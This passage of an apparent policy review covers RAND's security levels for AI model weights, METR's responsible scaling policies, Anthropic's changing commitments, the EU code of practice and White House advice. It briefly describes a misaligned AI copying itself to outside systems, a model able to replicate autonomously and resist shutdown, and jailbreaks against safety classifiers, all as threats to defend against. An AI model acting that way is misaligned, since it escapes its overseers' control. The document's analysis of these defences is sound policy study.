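- **SL5** puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except when they are in production use. Everyone who enters is supervised, and there are eight independent layers.

RAND was less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It defined SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 it said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

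### What the experts could not agree on

The scores are judgements based on interviews with 32 experts, according to RAND's account of its methods, or 31, according to its conclusion. Of the 32, fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on drafts, and then argued in person at workshops. Most scored fewer than half of the routes. RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average, and it overruled experts only when known cases contradicted them. One reviewer from CNAS and one from RAND then examined the report.

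Gladstone had spoken to many more people, but RAND published its interview questions, the make-up of its sample and every score, and it thanked 18 of the experts by name. A reader who thinks that 4 is too high for bribery can see which level would change if the score were lower. The large share of company staff is both a strength and a weakness, since they know what is practical in a laboratory but would also have to work under the measures.

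The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, weaker attackers, and the contents of SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3 and disagreed fundamentally about the levels above it. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about both controls the adviser proposed to Northmere, the invented company in the first section. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered a cap on outgoing data extremely useful and cheap, while others said it would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

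There was more agreement that nobody yet knows how feasible the AI-specific attacks are. RAND also warned that its scores could be too low overall. Many of the national security experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on public cases would miss them.

### Why RAND called them benchmarks

RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A standard would need settled wording and an agreed way to check each item, and RAND thought the experts disagreed too much and the field was changing too fast for that. A security team can still compare its system with the list for a given level. A system that falls short on many items probably can't stop the attacker that level is meant to stop, but departing from one item may be fine if the team has a better solution.

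RAND also weighed a flexible framework against a prescriptive list. A flexible framework lets each company decide what good security means, so two companies can reach very different answers. A prescriptive list fixes this but may draw attention away from a company's particular weaknesses. RAND leaned towards the list because the theft of a dangerous model would harm people outside the company. It cautioned that spending more on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model weights if an insider takes a bribe.

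RAND covered the sequence from the asset up to the controls, but not the later steps that end in a test of completion. It addressed its advice to developers' security teams and left it to companies, through their own safety frameworks, and to governments to decide which models needed which level, and by when. RAND announced the report in its newsletter for "policy people" on 30 May 2024.

### Filling the gaps

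The first gap was enforcement. In another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how the United States makes private companies protect dangerous or sensitive things. Their cases included nuclear power, chemical plants, electricity, health records and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews, using the security levels as a reference point.

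Successful regimes, they found, have an overseer with authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less. Mitch and colleagues then sketched four options for AI:

| Option | Who has to comply | Main check and sanction | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections and government break-in tests; fines or suspension | High | High |
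| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government business | Outside audits; loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Outside audits; loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

They did not choose between the options, arguing that the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI will become. Only the first option was likely to produce defences against states, and it would need a new act of Congress. They cited TIME's account of Gladstone's interviews as evidence that competition was making laboratories careless, so Gladstone's anonymous witnesses have had some effect on later advice.

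The second gap was algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. RAND had set these aside in 2024 because they were so hard to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) returned to them. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A thief who stole enough of them could build a comparable model without stealing any weights.

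Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes and defined five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. Careless conversations and conference talks are serious risks to insights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. A company can aim for different levels for its weights and its insights. The top two levels for insights could restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because the secrets are part of everyday work. They call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave it to others to judge which insights deserve which level.

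In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo called for a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House's security and science offices. He argued that companies would spend too little on security on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and lose ground to rivals if they alone slow down to improve it. The essay links to Gladstone's second report, which had also called for SL5.

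The proposal assigns specific jobs to specific agencies, which Gladstone's first plan mostly didn't do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and the Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware. The Defense or Energy Department would build small prototype facilities, then lead the construction of a full, government-owned SL5 data centre costing tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems, sometimes with an insider's login. These exercises would test whether the work was complete. The essay doesn't say where the tens of billions would come from.

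### Turning SL5 into a standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has started to write detailed requirements for SL5, the top level. Its first draft, version 0.1, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers what takes longest to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting.

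Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of these controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay keeps the original text, fills some of the blanks and adds guidance. One control requires entrance vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors at "organization-defined locations", which the SL5 draft defines as every entry and exit point of the areas that hold protected information. Another control requires two people to authorise certain commands. The draft lets the developer choose the commands, but says the list should emphasise operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. It also requires at least one of the two people to have the highest internal clearance for any operation on weights.

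This form makes SL5 easier to adopt for a company that already follows the catalogue. Its staff have procedures and records for the numbered controls, so they can see what SL5 adds without having to match a new document to their own system. An auditor can also check each addition under a familiar number. Thiergart and colleagues give similar reasons, and add that high-security organisations already trust the catalogue. A developer that has never used it gets much less help, because it has to put the underlying controls in place first. The draft is only a partial overlay, and later versions are supposed to map SL5 onto existing Defense Department requirements.

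The system Thiergart and colleagues describe is closer to an intelligence agency's than a software company's. Development takes place on a network with no outside connections, in buildings modelled on the rooms used for classified material in the United States. The weights sit in enclaves within that network, behind a physical limit on outgoing data that is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks, and the researchers leave open whether this would make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model.

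The draft is wider in scope than RAND's original report, which focused on theft. It also covers sabotage, and it treats a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider. Many defences against spies should also help against such an AI, so RAND's scale may help prevent loss of control. Measures aimed specifically at such an AI are left for a later version.

The draft's acknowledgments include security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Three of the contributors, including Anthropic's deputy security chief, also helped with RAND's 2024 report. Involving the people who would have to carry out the advice is an effective way to deliver it, since they already know it, but it doesn't commit their employers to following it.

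### Who uses the levels, and for what

Mitch and colleagues list RAND's report among the sources behind the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with NIST's catalogue and several industry standards. They do not say which company relied on which source, so the list is evidence only that the report was cited.

Google DeepMind went further and wrote one of RAND's levels into its framework. According to Nevo, the lead researcher behind the levels, the company planned SL2 for models that could bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". By RAND's definition, SL2 should stop opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders, and Nevo thought it was too low for these models. He found no concrete security commitment from OpenAI even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was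 describing the second version of each company's framework, so these details may be out of date.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text drafted by independent experts, has a softer requirement. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. RAND's third class of attackers is much the same, but the code's security commitment does not mention SL3 or any other level. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company could comply with this clause by reporting that its protections align only a little. It can also replace the code's listed protections with others that achieve the same objectives, and none of the security commitment applies to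 a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

RAND's influence on vocabulary is unusually easy to trace, because a company that uses "SL2" in its policy almost certainly took the term from RAND. Its influence on behaviour is harder to establish, because developers were already planning to match their security to the danger of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before RAND's final report, and RAND says it designed the levels to fit such policies. Although the levels don't strengthen a developer's commitments, they give developers and their regulators common terms that make weak commitments easier to recognise.

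Public estimates of how much protection developers have achieved are loose. In 2024, many of RAND's experts understood that organisations had already implemented many of the measures for the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices in the lower security levels for insights. Nevo thought that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier system while defending it against a leading state's top-priority operation. He expected that achieving this would take years, even in an emergency. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 is consistent with that estimate.

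All these estimates come from people who devised the levels or are working towards the highest one, so they know the subject well but have an interest in showing that there is more to do. They do not assign a level to any named company or report an inspection. Saying that a company is "at SL3" can also mean two things. It can mean that the company has the measures on RAND's list, which an auditor can check, or that it can stop a crime syndicate, which only an attack or a very realistic simulation would show. A company can have all the measures and still be unable to stop a syndicate.

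### Objections to the levels

Few state operations have a state's full resources behind them. By RAND's definitions, the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, with budgets of up to $10 million, but only a handful of top-priority ones, with budgets of up to $1 billion. A developer at SL4 would force a state to use one of that handful. This is a good argument for SL4 but a weaker one for going on to SL5, which is worth the cost only if a model is valuable enough for a state to use a top-priority operation on it. Some of RAND's experts think nothing can seriously hinder a determined state. If they are right, SL5 would cost billions and give a false sense of security.

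A scale with lists also encourages box-ticking. RAND accepted this risk, and its best protection against it is the testing built into the higher levels. At SL3, an elite outside team with substantial funding sees the design and code and tries to break in. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to steal the weights. If they succeed, the security is inadequate even if the company has met every listed requirement. Failure is weaker evidence that the security is good, because commercial testers can't imitate everything a state can do. Nevo therefore wanted intelligence agencies to run the exercises, which would require governments to find the staff and companies to let the agencies attack their systems.

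The objection that strict security would slow research is harder to answer. RAND said that SL4 and SL5 would require real sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and its experts disputed these measures most. Mitch and colleagues add that strict rules could favour rich companies over small ones and slow American developers while Chinese rivals carry on. Nevo's reply is "optionality", which means building the tools and facilities for SL5 now and using them only if a model turns out to need them. Thiergart and colleagues' main example, a developer whose models do much of its AI research, suggests another answer. Such a company would earn more from internal work and less from serving customers, so it would lose less by isolating its network than a developer would today.

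Optionality is the more practical of the two replies, since a company can prepare without slowing its researchers much. But somebody has to pay for buildings and chips that may go unused, and the developer has to recognise the danger at least six months before it needs the protection. Moving to SL5 also can't protect weights that a thief has already copied.

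## METR's conditional commitments and the safety policies of AI companies

RAND left developers to decide which of their models needed which level of security. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI agents, had already recommended a way to decide. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, advised developers to state in advance which dangerous capabilities would require which protections, and to pause if they could not provide those protections. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. METR called a full set of them a responsible scaling policy, though "safety framework" is now the more general term.

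Few recommendations about frontier AI have been adopted as widely as METR's conditional commitments. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and the European Union has a code of practice with a similar structure. But in February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to adopt such commitments, dropped its pledge to pause.

### A promise made in advance

A developer following METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) would name the capabilities it could not yet handle safely (limits) and the measures it relied on to contain catastrophic risks (protections). It would test for early signs that a model was nearing a limit (evaluation). If a model passed a limit before the protections were adequate, the developer would pause work on more capable models and handle the dangerous one with caution (response). Outsiders could check that the developer kept its commitments, and it could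 not change the policy hastily or secretly (accountability).

METR illustrated this with biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need to stop users, including its own staff, from getting such help, and to keep thieves from taking the weights and using them without restrictions. If the developer could not stop misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should protect the weights as well as possible and not develop more models with that ability until its security improved.

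METR's other example was a capability it studied itself, "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with this capability could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar obstacles, and it might be impractical to shut down. For more extreme abilities, such as causing human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

The conditional form was meant to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Development would continue until tests found dangerous abilities and then pause, which offered something both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought the worry premature. The two groups would only have to agree on the warning signs, and *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, an early commentary, counted this among the idea's attractions. The approach depends on tests that catch real dangers without constant false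 alarms, and METR admitted that the science was too new to guarantee such tests.

METR also allowed an exception in some scenarios, where a developer might continue if it thought its rivals' work posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer should then tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

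The policies were a first step that companies could take without waiting for a law. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It revised its page a month later because readers worried that people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the recommendation. METR wrote that it had already been consulting several parties, and linked to statements by Anthropic, a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary. The advice had therefore probably reached Anthropic privately before publication. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky and Painter were both involved in Anthropic's change of course in 2026.

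### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability thresholds, one of which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not define "significantly".

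Anthropic does not name a test or a passing score either. Its first policy relied on tests specified in advance. Because fixed tests could miss new dangers or overstate the risk, it switched in October 2024 to arguing that each model was far enough below the threshold. Its later experience with biology suggests that a single score would have done little to establish how risky a model was. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

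Anthropic says that when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it applies the protections anyway. For this threshold, the protections are its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger them, in May 2025. The measures include programs called classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and extra security for the model's weights. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks", or ways of getting round the safeguards. It has promised to keep protections at least this strong whatever other developers do.

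In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers as all the participants in its paid programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with the programmes it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Unlike most of the advice in the earlier sections, this commitment has a responsible actor, a deadline and a test of completion. However, Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

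Anthropic's staff draft a risk report, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. An outside review is required if the trust asks for one, or if two conditions are both met: a model crosses a much higher threshold, for automating AI research, and the public version of the report leaves out important evidence. For the weapons threshold, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's growth, therefore usually helps decide whether its protections are good enough.

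### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

METR hoped in 2023 that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before the end of that year, and Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework by May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish how they would test for and limit severe risks from their models. Four more companies have joined since.

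By late 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. Some important developers were missing altogether. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight companies and gives no framework for three of them: DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) and Alibaba Cloud.

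METR had predicted that third parties would compare and criticise the policies, and it did much of this work itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) set out what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies shared, with excerpts from each. A later edition covers all twelve companies. A developer writing its first policy can use the comparison to see what its competitors have promised, and its staff can show their managers what their draft is missing.

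A list of common elements is also biased towards what companies already accept, because it leaves out an unusually strong promise if only one developer makes it. METR says that including a policy in its index is not an endorsement, but a company can still present doing what most others do as good practice.

### A framework to fill in

In 2025 METR wrote a framework for an imaginary developer, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. The first version drew mainly on the third draft of the EU's code of practice and partly on *Common Elements*. METR offered it in English, French and Chinese, as a PDF and as an editable document, and gave up its copyright so that anyone could reuse the text without permission. After the EU published the final code, METR revised the example to match. It also wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a simpler template for developers of less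 capable models, which starts with cheap preliminary tests.

A small developer may agree that it should have a framework but put off writing one, because somebody has to choose the headings and work out how to word a threshold. With METR's document, that person can start by editing an existing text. The same convenience led three American states to borrow a template for their school guidance. Developers had another reason to use METR's document, since the EU would soon expect one of this kind from them. The Chinese version could also help companies whose governments METR was unlikely to influence.

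A company can complete METR's template without making the difficult decisions. METR left placeholders for details that depend on the developer, and a company can fill these with vague thresholds as easily as with strict ones. METR wrote in *Published company policies* that its examples were illustrative and not recommendations, and in the revised *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that the text did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. A busy company may overlook these caveats. The template's influence is also hard to measure, because it is in the public domain and anyone may copy it without attribution.

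### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful models, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. The European Commission's AI Office therefore organised the drafting of a code of practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies.

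Three working groups of independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups, with six vice-chairs. About 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national authorities. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

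The experts dropped the performance indicators that an earlier draft had attached to its measures. This made the code shorter and more flexible, but it also removed much of the basis for checking whether a company had completed a measure. The AI Office therefore has to judge for itself whether a company has done enough.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, although it has its own framework.

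Much of the safety chapter corresponds to what METR had recommended, as the table shows.

| METR's component (2023) | Closest part of the EU code (2025) |
|---|---|
| Limits: capabilities too dangerous to handle with current protections | Criteria, set by the company, for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable |
| Protections: measures needed to contain the risk | Safety measures and a security goal |
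| Evaluation: tests for early warning signs | A report to the AI Office before a model's release, covering its risks and any outside evaluations |
| Response: a pause if protections fall behind | Go/no-go decisions on developing, releasing and using a model |
| Accountability: outside checks, no hidden changes | Named people responsible for risk, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious incidents |

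The resemblance is strongest in how developers respond to risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to proceed with development or release only if they consider the systemic risks acceptable. This is close to METR's pause, except that METR wanted developers to name the dangerous capabilities beforehand.

The code also adds duties that a voluntary policy could not impose. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Because the office enforces the Act and not the code, Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show in another way that it meets them.

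METR probably influenced the EU code through the companies. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* claims that METR introduced the concept of these policies in 2023. Anthropic says that the principles behind the voluntary frameworks "helped to inform" the EU code and laws in California and New York. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research institute, also calls the companies' frameworks a foundation for all three. Williams and Freund thank Markus Anderljung, one of the code's vice-chairs, for comments on their article, so they had contact with someone who knew how the code was written. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the code's safety measures with what developers were already doing.

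None of this shows what the code would have contained without METR. The AI Act already required developers to evaluate models and reduce risks, so any code would have covered protections and evaluation. The influence also went in both directions. The EU's experts could draw on frameworks that companies had written after METR's advice. METR then based its template for safety frameworks on the code, and by 2025 companies could adopt that template.

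### Anthropic drops the pledge

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. It removed this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

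The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections, publish a risk report every three to six months, and set public safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Stronger measures, such as security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, are now recommendations to all developers. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety.

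Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

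Anthropic added that the highest protections might be impossible for one company to provide, and quoted RAND's warning about SL5 in support. RAND had meant the warning as a reason for government to help, but Anthropic used it to justify promising less until government did.

Williams and Freund mention another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could have brought expensive protections or even a pause. This is a flaw in if-then commitments when the company that pays for the protections also interprets the tests. An outside judge would remove much of the incentive, but Anthropic chose instead to weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold.

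METR had already included its exception for reckless rivals in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy had a narrow version for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's second version widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 changed the default from strong protections, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them, to weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. METR had also wanted a company that used the exception to admit openly that its work was unsafe. Anthropic kept part of this, since its risk reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

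Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its framing in 2023, led the work on the new version. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Painter, by then METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that he liked the risk reports and the public goals but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a flexible policy lets danger build up with no clear moment to stop. He took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with its models.

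Others asked whether Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had reviewed Gladstone's plan, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky, who thought specific commitments had been a mistake, was not at Anthropic when it made them. The company could point to its escape clause, but some of its supporters had encouraged a stronger reading. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic researcher had presented such policies as a concrete alternative to campaigners' vague demands for a pause. Williams and Freund say many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

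Their own view of the new policy became more favourable as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the risk reports.

### Thresholds that move

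Anthropic had already weakened its pledge somewhat before 2026. Autonomous replication, METR's own example of a dangerous capability, originally triggered stronger protections. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the capability dangerous enough at the levels it had first considered. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that terrorists were more likely to use a jailbreak. That may be true, but RAND considered insiders a serious enough threat to include in SL3, and Anthropic made the change shortly before it first activated ASL-3 later that month.

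The threshold for automating AI research has been even less stable. Anthropic has revised it twice since version 3.0. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, so that two years of normal progress fit into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

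In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows progress enough to keep its overall pace level. It reasoned that progress would then be unlikely to accelerate further. An outsider would struggle to check whether this exception applies, because that depends on estimating how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

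The commitments may still have had an effect despite these changes. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones covering biological weapons. This is implementation, a higher grade of uptake than copying a policy's headings, although the evidence that the commitments caused it comes from Anthropic itself. The commitments seem to have worked best where the protection was affordable and one company could build it alone.

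Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the pledge. Anthropic now commissions a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. The EU's powers are the most serious check so far, though each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and regulators have to decide whether those criteria are good enough.

Developers helped shape the advice, which helps explain why it was widely adopted and why it is weak. METR consulted the people who would have to carry out its recommendation, so it produced something they could accept, including an exception for competition. It also depends on developers for access to their models, as in its 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents. But METR published the components of its recommendation before most companies had adopted any of them, so anyone can now see that Anthropic kept the evaluation and most of the accountability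 but gave up much of the response.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had dropped the pledge nine months earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. It would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger, so no threshold seems to have triggered it.

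Anthropic's pause came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This weakens the argument that a company can't afford to slow down alone, though six weeks is a short delay and Anthropic chose its length. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considered the company's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, the kind of rule METR had hoped the voluntary policies would lead to.

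## Advice to the White House from 2023 to 2026

Only a government could impose the mandatory testing that Amodei called for. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so most federal policy has come from the White House, often through executive orders, which tell federal agencies what to do. An adviser who wants an executive order has to persuade only a few officials, but the next president can quickly revoke it.

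### RAND and Biden's order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order, including the reporting rules, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until 2022.

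Critics saw undue influence by Open Philanthropy, which had close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival. They thought its money had drawn the White House's attention to speculative dangers and away from present ones such as discrimination. RAND confirmed that its researchers had taken part and defended their work by saying that its mission was to inform policy.

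RAND confirmed that its staff took part in the drafting, which is stronger evidence of influence than most advisers can offer. Open Philanthropy's grants don't show that it chose the content. It paid for researchers who already worried about catastrophic risk, so it didn't need to tell them what to recommend. But its money did increase the number of such researchers available when officials wanted help.

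President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had never put it into law, so Trump could end it alone.

### More than 10,000 comments

Three days later Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. In February the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. With so many comments, any sensible idea probably appeared in several of them, so a match between one comment and the plan is weak evidence of influence.

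Advisers now had to frame their proposals for an administration that had just scrapped Biden's approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* presented security as a way to win public trust and so speed up the use of AI. The federation took several proposals it had originally written for Congress and explained how the executive branch could carry them out. It also reminded the administration that Trump had started the government's public inventory of its own AI systems in his first term.

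In *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called above all for a comprehensive national security strategy for AI. It also proposed "Victory Visas" for foreign AI specialists. It warned that once AI systems did much of the research on new ones, small acts of covert sabotage could compound until the United States lost its lead. It wanted the government to help developers prepare for SL5, RAND's highest security level, while leaving them to decide whether to move to it. The preparation would let them reach SL5 within one to three months of deciding to.

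The institute was then leading the SL5 Task Force, so it was asking the government to support its own project. The task force's later draft allows six months instead of one to three, which suggests that the first estimate was optimistic.

The institute's letter ended by allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution".

### What the plan took up

The White House published the plan in July 2025. The table compares six proposals with the closest measures in it.

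| Proposal | Adviser | Closest measure in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help private developers prepare for SL5 | Institute for Security and Technology | Protection of commercial and government innovation from cyber threats and other security risks | Altered |
| Let developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law | Institute for Security and Technology | None | Absent |
| Create a clearinghouse where developers confidentially report dangerous capabilities | Federation of American Scientists | A centre for sharing AI threat information among operators of critical infrastructure (AI-ISAC) | Altered |
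| Create a voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents | Federation of American Scientists | Updated guidance on responding to incidents, and better sharing of information on vulnerabilities | Altered |
| Make the federal AI Safety Institute a "key pillar" of policy | Federation of American Scientists | A large role for the institute under its new name, CAISI | Matched |
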